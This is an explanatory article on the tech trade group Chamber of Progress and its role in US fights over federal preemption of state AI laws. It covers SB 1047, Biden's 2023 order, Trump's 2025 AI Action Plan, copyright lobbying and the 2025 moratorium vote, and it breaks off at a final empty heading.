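# Chamber of Progress on federal AI policy and the preemption of state AI laws

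## What Chamber of Progress is and what preemption means

Chamber of Progress is an American trade association, funded by large technology companies, that lobbies on technology policy. It calls itself center-left and aims much of its work at Democrats. In AI policy, it has joined a long-running argument over whether Congress or the state legislatures should write the rules. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposal to suspend state AI laws, and Congress was still weighing a national standard in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

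Chamber of Progress is separate from two better-known organizations with similar names. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the country's largest business federation, and the Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank.

### Founding, money and control

Adam Kovacevich incorporated Chamber of Progress in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. He had previously worked for Democrats in Congress, spent more than a decade at Google, where he eventually led the US policy team, and then run government relations for the scooter company Lime. The group is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. Such groups may lobby and do not have to disclose publicly how much each backer pays. Gizmodo reported that Kovacevich refused to give the amounts when an interviewer asked, and said that most associations keep them private.

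The names of the group's backers are public. Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) listed thirteen at the launch, including Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber and the self-driving car company Waymo. Apple was not among them, but Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) named Apple and Google as funders in September 2025. By that autumn, the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were also funding the group. It lists its partners on its website, and it referred a federal court to that list in a June 2026 brief filed jointly with the free-speech organization FIRE (2026) and three other groups.

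These companies pay, but they have no seat on the board. The group routinely states that its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions" and that it does not speak for any one of them. Kovacevich explained the arrangement to Frost and Lagana (2022), in *Adam Kovacevich*. In his experience, companies that ran their own trade associations ended up vetoing one another. Meanwhile, public interest groups on the left were coming under pressure to refuse company money and oppose industry, which left a gap in the center. He told prospective partners that he wanted them "70% thrilled" to have an "effective bulldog" and "30% begrudgingly tolerant of the rest."

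That pitch suggests the rule gives the group only limited independence. No single company can block a position, but a dissatisfied company can stop paying. Because the amounts are private, outsiders cannot tell how much losing any one company would hurt the group. Kovacevich also told Frost and Lagana that he looked for partners with "a policy or political target on their back" or with trouble getting into a market, so the group recruits companies that already want something from government.

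### The quarrel over "progressive"

Critics objected on the day of the launch. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns to break up the largest technology companies, published a statement, *Latest Big Tech Front Group Admits Plans To Trick Lawmakers* (2021), accusing the group of trading political favors to avoid break-ups. Its director, Sarah Miller, repeated the charge in Mother Jones (2021), calling the group "astroturf", meaning a corporate campaign disguised as a grassroots one. Jane Chung of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, described it as a front that used progressive slogans to advance corporate interests. Some conservatives agreed. Mike Davis of the Internet Accountability Project told The Washington Times (2021) that Democrats should refuse to meet with it.

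The group named its funders from the first day, but critics complain that it supports popular Democratic causes to win goodwill, which it then uses to resist regulation. Its record contains evidence for both sides. Its first campaign supported the For the People Act, a Democratic voting-rights bill, and it also backed higher corporate taxes. On labor, however, it has gone against the unions. It opposed efforts in California to reclassify ride-hailing and delivery drivers as employees, and in April 2021 it welcomed the vote by Amazon workers in Alabama against forming a union.

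Kovacevich answers that a progressive need not be reflexively hostile to business. He told MediaPost that he wanted "a healthy debate about what it means to be progressive" (*Google Veteran Launches Tech Policy Organization*). When a European lobbying watchdog criticized the group's work on social media rules, Chamber of Progress (2026) repeated that its partners have no vote or veto and argued that existing European law already addressed the same issues.

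Some Democrats welcomed the group. Representative Ami Bera of California said in the launch announcement that New Democrats were "excited to work with" it. He was then vice chair for outreach of the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of 94 moderate House Democrats. Sludge's *House Dem Celebrates the Launch of a Big Tech Lobbying Group* (2021) reported that Kovacevich had been on the coalition's founding staff, and that since 2013 Google's political action committee had given Bera $10,000 and Amazon's had given him $6,500. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who has sponsored antitrust bills against the large platforms, was unimpressed and called the group the tech companies' own Chamber of Commerce.

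The label "center-left" is probably most accurate when applied to the group's audience. Kovacevich said he was speaking to the moderate Democrat who has worries about technology but "isn't ready to throw the whole industry overboard." The party does have such a wing, and it disagrees with the one Miller speaks for.

### The letter against SB 1047

The group's campaign against a California bill, SB 1047, shows its general approach to AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. It dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The final version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them.

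A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down completely. From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. More generally, it would have had to take reasonable care that the model did not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill's examples of critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

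On August 28, 2024, with the State Assembly about to consider the bill, the group and at least seven other organizations wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it. The co-signers included the trade association NetChoice and the free-market R Street Institute. In the letter, as extracted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), the signatories quoted the bill's language on weapons of mass destruction and called these harms "theoretical", but said the damage to California's "innovation economy" was "all too real". They predicted "burdensome compliance costs" and uncertainty over which models the law would reach, though the extract includes no dollar figure for either.

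The contrast is weaker than it looks because the harm and the bill's costs were both forecasts. In 2024, no AI model had caused a mass-casualty attack, and the bill had not taken effect. The two sides disagreed about how to treat a very large harm whose likelihood is low or unknown. The signatories wanted evidence of danger before the state imposed costs. The bill's supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thought evidence of this kind of harm would come too late.

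Supporters also answered the complaint about cost. Wiener argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models for catastrophic risks, so the bill mostly required them to keep that promise, and that the $100 million threshold excluded startups. The AI company Anthropic, which had criticized an earlier draft, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The complaint about uncertain scope was stronger, because a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, and courts work out the meaning of "reasonable care" case by case.

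Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He agreed with Wiener, however, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The dispute also split Democrats. A Democratic legislature passed the bill, but former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. When the group announced its letter, it criticized the bill's content and did not ask for a federal law instead. A lobby can oppose a particular state bill and still accept that states may regulate AI. Supporting preemption goes further, because preemption removes good and bad state laws alike.

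### How federal law displaces state law

Each American state has its own legislature, courts and attorney general, and can regulate business within its borders without federal permission. Congress can regulate commerce that crosses state lines, which includes nearly all of the AI industry, so state and federal authority overlap. When state and federal laws conflict, valid federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, and the state can no longer apply its own. The federal law is usually an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under one. An executive order, a president's directive to federal agencies, does not ordinarily override a state statute by itself.

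Courts recognize three forms of preemption.

**Express preemption** occurs when Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. Such clauses still lead to lawsuits over how broadly to read phrases like "related to."

**Field preemption** does not require such a clause. Courts infer it where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic, and the federal field did not cover economics.

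**Conflict preemption** is narrower and removes only state rules that conflict with federal law. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out state claims against makers of generic drugs over weak warning labels because federal law forbade those makers to change the labels on their own. A conflict also exists when a company could obey both laws but the state rule would defeat a federal purpose. In 2000 the Court held that a state-law suit could not in effect make airbags compulsory, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety restraints.

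Field and conflict preemption both depend on existing federal rules, and Congress has passed no general AI safety law. The political fight is therefore almost entirely about express preemption, and specifically about the wording of a clause that Congress has not yet enacted.

That clause can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. A ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. For example, a clause in federal medical device law bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A floor does little for companies that complain of a "patchwork", the industry's usual word for differing state laws, because states can still set different rules above it.

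A moratorium forbids states to enforce their laws for a fixed period. Unlike a floor or a ceiling, it does not have to come with a federal rule. Congress imposed one in 1998, when it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016, so a moratorium's time limit does not prevent a later Congress from prolonging it.

### One state rule under three federal laws

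A state might require every developer of a frontier model to publish a full safety plan covering which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what results would make it delay a release, and who inside the company decides. SB 1047 contained such a requirement, and California enacted a narrower law built around published safety frameworks in 2025.

Congress might first pass a floor that requires developers to publish a two-page summary of their safety testing. The state's rule survives, so a developer there still publishes the full plan, and a neighboring state may go further and demand an outside audit. People in states with no AI law now get at least the summary. In practice the strictest large state may set the standard for everyone, because a plan published in one state can be read in all of them.

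If the same two-page summary is a ceiling instead, the developer must still provide it, but the state can no longer require the full plan. How much the public loses depends on where Congress sets the standard and which state laws the clause covers. A ceiling that required full plans would take nothing away from this state and would extend its rule to the whole country. A clause covering only safety disclosures by developers would leave a state law against AI-generated sexual images in place, but one covering any state law "relating to artificial intelligence" might override it.

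Under a three-year moratorium with no federal rule, the state's law stays on the books, but the attorney general cannot enforce it, so developers can choose what to publish. When the three years end, the state can enforce its law again unless Congress has extended the moratorium or passed a permanent measure.

Bills can mix these types. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026 that joined a federal framework to preemption with an expiry date.

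## Two White House plans: Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan

Without an AI law from Congress, two presidents set federal policy mostly by instructing their agencies. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and published a replacement, the AI Action Plan, on July 23, 2025. Neither displaced state law, but both mattered to technology companies because federal agencies collect information from them, enforce existing laws against them and buy their software.

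### What Biden's order required

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden wrote that AI held "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril." The order's firmest requirement was a duty to report. According to *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024), large developers and cloud providers had to share safety information with the government. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations, a figure California's SB 1047 later used, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

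Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. A developer had to report its test results, but it did not need permission to release a model or the outside audit that SB 1047 called for.

Biden told the Commerce Department to study watermarks and other labels for AI-generated content and then write guidance. That guidance was meant mainly for federal agencies' own content and did not require private companies to label anything.

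Other instructions affected far more of the economy. Few developers were near 10^26 operations in 2023, but employers and landlords across the country already used automated screening. Biden directed the Justice Department to coordinate the enforcement of civil rights laws against discrimination by automated systems, and the Labor Department to write best practices for employers and guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring. He also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that he could not simply order to act, to use its powers to protect competition in AI. At the time, the FTC was suing Amazon and Facebook's parent company, Meta, under antitrust law. Both companies had backed Chamber of Progress at its launch.

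Biden's order set a slower process for copyright. It asked the head of the patent office to recommend possible executive actions, including on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, after the Copyright Office finished a study. The study was still incomplete when Trump revoked the order.

Biden acknowledged that an executive order had limits. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that he pressed Congress to pass bills on privacy and protecting children.

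### Four trade groups and one order

NetChoice, which later signed the letter against SB 1047 with Chamber of Progress, immediately opposed the order. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order an "AI red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market. The Washington Times (2023) grouped NetChoice with other industry and free-market critics who feared the order would stifle innovation and weaken the country in its race with China.

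The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more positive. In its *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology center, argued that competition with China made it imperative for the United States to lead on "risk-based" AI rules. He called the order a step toward that goal but complained that its short, overlapping deadlines left businesses too little time to comment. TechNet, an association of technology executives, issued its statement before Biden signed the order. It listed the benefits of AI and called it crucial to address "the genuine risks", but took almost no position on the order's details.

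Google and Amazon funded Chamber of Progress and also belonged to NetChoice, which attacked the order, and TechNet, which politely welcomed it the same day. Chamber of Progress' list of backers is therefore no guide to its view of the order.

There is no readily available statement from Chamber of Progress on the signing of Biden's order in October 2023, its revocation in January 2025 or the Action Plan in July 2025. There are also no readily available comments from the group to the agencies that carried out the order, or a submission to the White House in March 2025, when Trump's advisers were collecting ideas for the plan. The group may have commented on any of these, since trade associations often speak through a reporter or file with an agency without announcing it.

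### The July 2024 statement

On the day Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Chamber of Progress issued a press release that praised his record on technology and mentioned the 2023 order. Kovacevich said Biden deserved "a lot of credit" and named two "historic wins": the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and the Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped 23 million households pay for internet service.

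Kovacevich did not mention AI in his quoted remarks, but the group discussed it in the next paragraph. It noted that advanced AI systems had appeared during Biden's term and wrote that Biden had responded by bringing companies together to make voluntary commitments and "with a sweeping executive order." Seven developers, including Amazon, Google and Meta, made the commitments in July 2023, promising to test their models before release and to work on ways of marking AI-generated content.

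In the release, the group did not name any provision of the order or say whether it had worked. "Sweeping" describes the order's scope, and The Washington Times used the same word in its story about the order's critics. The release was also a tribute to a departing president, so complaints would have been out of place. The group was comfortable including the order in a friendly account of Biden's record, but calling that an endorsement would overstate it.

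Five weeks later the group signed the letter against SB 1047. The two documents are compatible, since a lobby can tolerate a duty to send test results to the Commerce Department and still oppose a stricter state law. But the letter makes it harder to believe that the group shared the reasoning behind the order's reporting rule. Biden wanted the reports partly because he feared that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons, a danger the signatories considered theoretical.

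### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) highlighted the loss of the requirement that developers share safety test results before releasing risky systems. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

Much of the rest remained in place for a time. According to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, agencies had already finished many of the reports and recommendations Biden had requested. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, another industry group, expected these to stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

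Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order calling for an AI Action Plan. CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reproduces the official summary, which gave the goal as sustaining and enhancing American "AI dominance". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then invited public comments until March 15, and the federal office NITRD later posted 10,068 of them. Some had little to do with AI safety. For example, NetChoice asked the administration to settle costly antitrust cases and work with Congress on a national privacy law.

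The plan that followed was 28 pages long and had three pillars. The first, on innovation, directed agencies to remove rules that slowed the development or use of AI, and also covered open models, worker training and government adoption. The second, on infrastructure, aimed to speed up permits for data centers, chip factories and power supply. The third, on diplomacy and security, called for exporting American AI to allies and enforcing export controls against rivals more strictly.

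Trump's plan kept some safety testing. A center in the Commerce Department would evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The main change was that the plan relied on cooperation instead of the compulsory reporting Biden had ordered.

### Money as pressure on the states

The Senate defeated the moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan came out. In the plan, the White House pursued some of the same ends through federal funding. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' ditches Biden guardrails, 'red tape'* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) reported that the plan recommended that agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate when making funding decisions". Agencies were to limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective.

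This is financial pressure, which is legally different from preemption. Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety plans and also applies for a federal grant to train workers in AI. Under the Action Plan, the agency could give the state a smaller grant, or none, if it decided that the safety law would make the training less useful. The law would still be enforceable, but the state legislature would have a reason to repeal it or not to pass it in the first place.

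The pressure is limited because the provision covers discretionary funding related to AI, and an agency has only as much choice over who gets that money as Congress has given it. The plan also limits the pressure by disclaiming any intent to interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. But it does not define "prudent", and this vagueness could help the administration, since a cautious state might avoid any rule that an official could dislike.

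The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, saw the provision as a partial revival of the moratorium. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), EPIC pointed out that senators had just rejected the moratorium. The two have similar purposes, but the provision's effect could be much weaker, because a state willing to lose the money can keep its law.

A second, less noticed provision of the plan asked the Federal Communications Commission to identify state AI rules that interfere with its duties under communications law, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025). The plan also asked the FTC to review Biden-era investigations and settlements that might "unduly burden AI innovation". Trump addressed state AI laws again in a December 2025 order.

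### The "woke AI" order

On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Vendors must supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" that a model should not favor. A vendor can show compliance by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives the model.

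The plan itself also recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risks.

Neutrality is difficult to test. Developers train a model to prefer some answers to others, and on a disputed political question there may be no answer that both sides accept as neutral. Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025) called the neutrality requirement a "time bomb" for technology companies, partly because other governments could copy it and demand different politics.

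Most of the industry welcomed the plan anyway. TechNet said it "strongly supports" it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), Neil Bradley praised it for tackling "conflicting state-level laws". Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members include Google, liked much of the plan but told Axios that in the "woke AI" order "politics are infecting the discussion" (*What we're hearing on the AI action plan*, 2025). A trade group could thus accept Trump's deregulation and object to his terms for chatbots without much risk.

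### Asking Trump for help on copyright

The clearest evidence of how Chamber of Progress dealt with Trump's AI program is on copyright, which the plan left out. IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* noted the omission but added that Trump's speech that day seemed to favor developers.

Developers train their models on enormous numbers of books, articles and images, usually without paying for them. They argue that this is fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent and that courts apply case by case.

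In September 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were holding AI back. Pozza's *Advancing AI Action Plan, OSTP Seeks Comment on Regulatory Barriers* traced the request to Trump's AI Action Plan. Chamber of Progress responded by proposing a new executive order. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the group wanted Trump to direct the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose the certification of large classes of plaintiffs and argue against "heavily compounded" statutory damages.

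The two requests are related. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each work that a company willfully infringed, without proving any financial loss. In a class action, a court can grant such an award for every work in the class. The group estimated the industry's possible liability at $1.5 trillion and called it "an existential risk" to AI companies, according to a press report reproduced on Kip Currier's ethics blog. That sum equals the maximum award for 10 million works.

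Actual payments have been far lower. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use, so the settlement is poor evidence of what training alone might cost. It does support the group's point that a company facing a huge theoretical award may settle under pressure before a higher court has ruled on the legal question. Authors respond that few of them could afford to sue a large developer alone, so without a class action many valid claims would never reach a court.

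Publishers were angry, and their trade association, Digital Content Next, accused the group of asking the White House to declare all AI training fair use in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech* (Pedigo, 2025). This goes beyond the order that Bloomberg Law described, which would have sent government lawyers to argue in court, where judges could have ignored them. But Pedigo was right about the group's aim, since its letter argued that the cases should fail under fair use.

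The request was unusual even among the group's allies. Whitford (2025), in *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use*, found that organizations on both sides of the dispute over AI training on copyrighted works mostly wanted to leave it to the courts. In March 2026, the White House called such training lawful but also urged courts to settle the question, according to IPO's *White House AI Policy Framework Says AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2026).

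### One standard for two presidents?

Chamber of Progress took the same substantive position on copyright under both presidents. Its *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024), published in Biden's last months, answered a statement by more than 10,500 creative professionals against unlicensed AI training. Adam Eisgrau, who led the group's copyright work, said that a licensing system "would seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law".

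Chamber of Progress did change its tactics. In 2024 Eisgrau pointed to the many court cases already under way, and a year later the group wanted the president to intervene in them. The litigation probably explains the change, since in the summer of 2025 a judge let authors sue Anthropic as a class, and the settlement followed within weeks. Party loyalty cannot explain it, because the group is center-left and the president was a Republican.

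Political neutrality in AI would be a harder test of whether Chamber of Progress judges both parties' policies by the same standard. Biden used federal guidance to push companies to prevent discrimination by AI, and Trump used federal contracts to push them away from what he considered liberal bias. A group could support Biden's policy and oppose Trump's on principle, because Congress has outlawed discrimination in hiring and housing but has never defined ideological neutrality for a chatbot. It could also oppose both as government interference in product design. The group's copyright argument doesn't test its consistency in this way, because it suited the group's funders whichever party held the White House.

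## The 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws

Two months before Trump published the Action Plan, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill mostly about taxes and spending. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes. Republicans could therefore hope to pass the moratorium without Democratic support.

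### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the provision on May 13, 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, it barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. The last category included software that uses statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so the provision applied to laws on tools for screening tenants and sorting résumés as well as laws on chatbots. The bill set no federal rules for AI companies to follow in the meantime.

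The exceptions let states charge reasonable fees and enforce laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI. States could also apply a requirement to AI if it came from federal law, or from a general law that treated comparable systems without AI in the same way. Shortly before the floor vote, Republicans added an exception for laws with criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson said this would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

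The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, as DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reported. The moratorium had attracted so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said in June she had not known it was in the bill.

### The Senate version and broadband money

The Senate's Byrd Rule lets senators remove parts of a reconciliation bill that do not affect the federal budget or affect it only incidentally. A simple ban on enforcing state AI laws could have been removed under this rule, so in June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of funding from BEAD, the $42.5 billion federal broadband program. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises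 on the chamber's rules, concluded that this complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy.

Republicans then revised the text to limit the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, which is how The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) described the Senate version. But MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* reported continuing debate over whether states could also lose access to larger infrastructure funds. The new money would have gone through the existing program, and critics feared that accepting it would put a state's original grant at risk.

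Divided equally among the 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, while BEAD's $42.5 billion comes to $850 million each. A state could fairly easily give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but few could afford to lose $850 million.

Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy reported that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed Cruz's proposal. On June 18, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, denounced it together, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reported. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also listed the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among conservative opponents. The White House supported the moratorium, which its AI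 adviser, David Sacks, called the "correct small government position", according to Birnbaum and Seddiq in *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which gives performers legal rights against AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and the use of a person's name or likeness.

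The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC argued that this condition could defeat the exemption's purpose, because a law written to stop AI imitations necessarily burdens AI more than other technologies. The ELVIS Act itself might not have qualified for the exemption.

The deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to delete the provision, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate approved the amendment 99–1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

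Gundani (2025) attributed Blackburn's reversal to fears that the moratorium would weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass federal protections before preempting state laws, but she did not oppose preemption in general.

The lopsided vote exaggerates how much senators opposed the idea, since even Cruz voted to delete the provision. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had little reason to defend the provision while Republican leaders struggled overnight to pass the whole bill, which passed 51–50. Congress took up preemption again within months.

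### Chamber of Progress during the fight

Chamber of Progress has no readily available statement for or against the moratorium at any stage, and no readily available source confirms that it signed an industry letter about it. It may still have taken a position. The "Chamber of Commerce" that Gundani lists among the moratorium's supporters is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which organized a joint letter to Senate leaders on June 9.

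The closest evidence comes from Colorado, which passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Kouri Marshall, Chamber of Progress' director of state government relations, wrote to Governor Jared Polis on behalf of the technology industry. On the day the U.S. House passed the moratorium, KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reported that Marshall wanted a special legislative session to delay the law until at least 2027, leaving time for "a more workable and equitable framework".

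KUNC's reporter described the delay as what business leaders wanted if Congress did not impose a moratorium, but quoted Marshall only about Colorado. Polis, a Democrat, had already signaled support for the federal proposal. In August, Colorado's legislature postponed the law to June 30, 2026, a shorter delay than Marshall had sought.

Marshall made a similar argument that month, after the moratorium's defeat, and told Bloomberg Government in *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025): "Lawmakers should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state." This argument appeals to a state's own economic interest, so a lobbyist can make it while hoping for federal preemption or while expecting the states to keep writing the rules.

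Chamber of Progress's earlier work suggests that it chose between state and federal authority case by case. Its website lists 2022 testimony against "anti-algorithm" bills in California and Minnesota, and a 2021 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about the INFORM Consumers Act, a federal bill that required online marketplaces to verify their high-volume sellers. In the letter's title, the group noted that 15 state legislatures had rejected the measure, using the states' decisions against a proposed federal law.

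### The patchwork argument

Supporters of the moratorium mainly argued that states were creating a patchwork of differing laws. They said this raises compliance costs and hurts small companies most, because they have the least money for lawyers. They also said that national companies end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere, which gives that state influence over the whole country. They concluded that Congress should step in.

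Chamber of Progress had made part of this argument in its letter against SB 1047, where it predicted "burdensome compliance costs". But it objected to the cost of a single state's bill, not the cost of differences between state laws. Other organizations, especially the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, made the fuller argument.

The claim that states were passing different laws relied heavily on a count of bills. In its June letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that state and local lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year. But the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported that of the nearly 700 AI bills that 45 states considered in 2024, only about 20%, roughly 140, became law. When the Senate voted in July 2025, the number of new state laws was still in the dozens, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

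Even the number of enacted laws is a poor measure of conflict between them, because a law against fake election videos does not make it harder to comply with one about hiring software. The broad bills that worried business most were also struggling. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reported in May 2025 that bills resembling Colorado's law had failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico. Virginia's governor vetoed another, and sponsors in Texas and Connecticut weakened theirs. However, Bloomberg Government counted five states with significant new AI-related laws by August, including California and Texas. Few national companies can ignore markets that large, so a handful of laws could still cause real difficulty.

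A more basic problem is that the cost estimates don't isolate the effect of states having different laws. NetChoice cited a U.S. Chamber of Commerce warning that extending Colorado's approach nationwide could mean 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less economic output by 2030. That warning is about the effects of strict regulation. If all 50 states adopted the same Colorado law, the patchwork would disappear, but the estimated loss would remain. An estimate of the patchwork's cost would have to compare 50 different laws with one law of similar strictness.

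The argument about small companies is more convincing. Reading a new law and documenting compliance costs a five-person company much the same as a larger one, but the small company has less revenue to pay for it. NetChoice cited research in which 65% of small businesses worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state laws, though that figure doesn't measure what they spent. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as Colorado partly did by sparing many businesses with fewer than 50 employees some of its law's paperwork.

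Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that companies operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws" wherever they are headquartered. If so, the patchwork of state laws is less of a practical problem, since a company that follows the strictest law everywhere has only one standard to meet. The Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) made this argument against preemption, saying that the states that had acted were increasingly setting de facto national standards. A company would still face a patchwork if two states had incompatible requirements, or if each required its own forms and audits.

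Crenshaw's claim is also hard to reconcile with Marshall's warning about driving innovation away. If a state's law applies to everyone who sells there, a company gains little by moving its offices elsewhere. Crenshaw's argument still raises a concern about democracy, because people in Texas cannot vote for the California legislators whose rules shape the products they use. That concern is a good reason for Congress to write a national standard, but a weaker reason to suspend state laws when it has no standard ready.

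Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress time to write federal rules. According to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, TechNet said the pause would help lawmakers build a framework in coordination with technology companies. But a moratorium could weaken the pressure on Congress to act. Companies facing many state laws have a strong reason to accept federal rules in exchange for relief, and a ten-year pause would have given them that relief before any federal rules were in place.

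### Removing protections without replacing them

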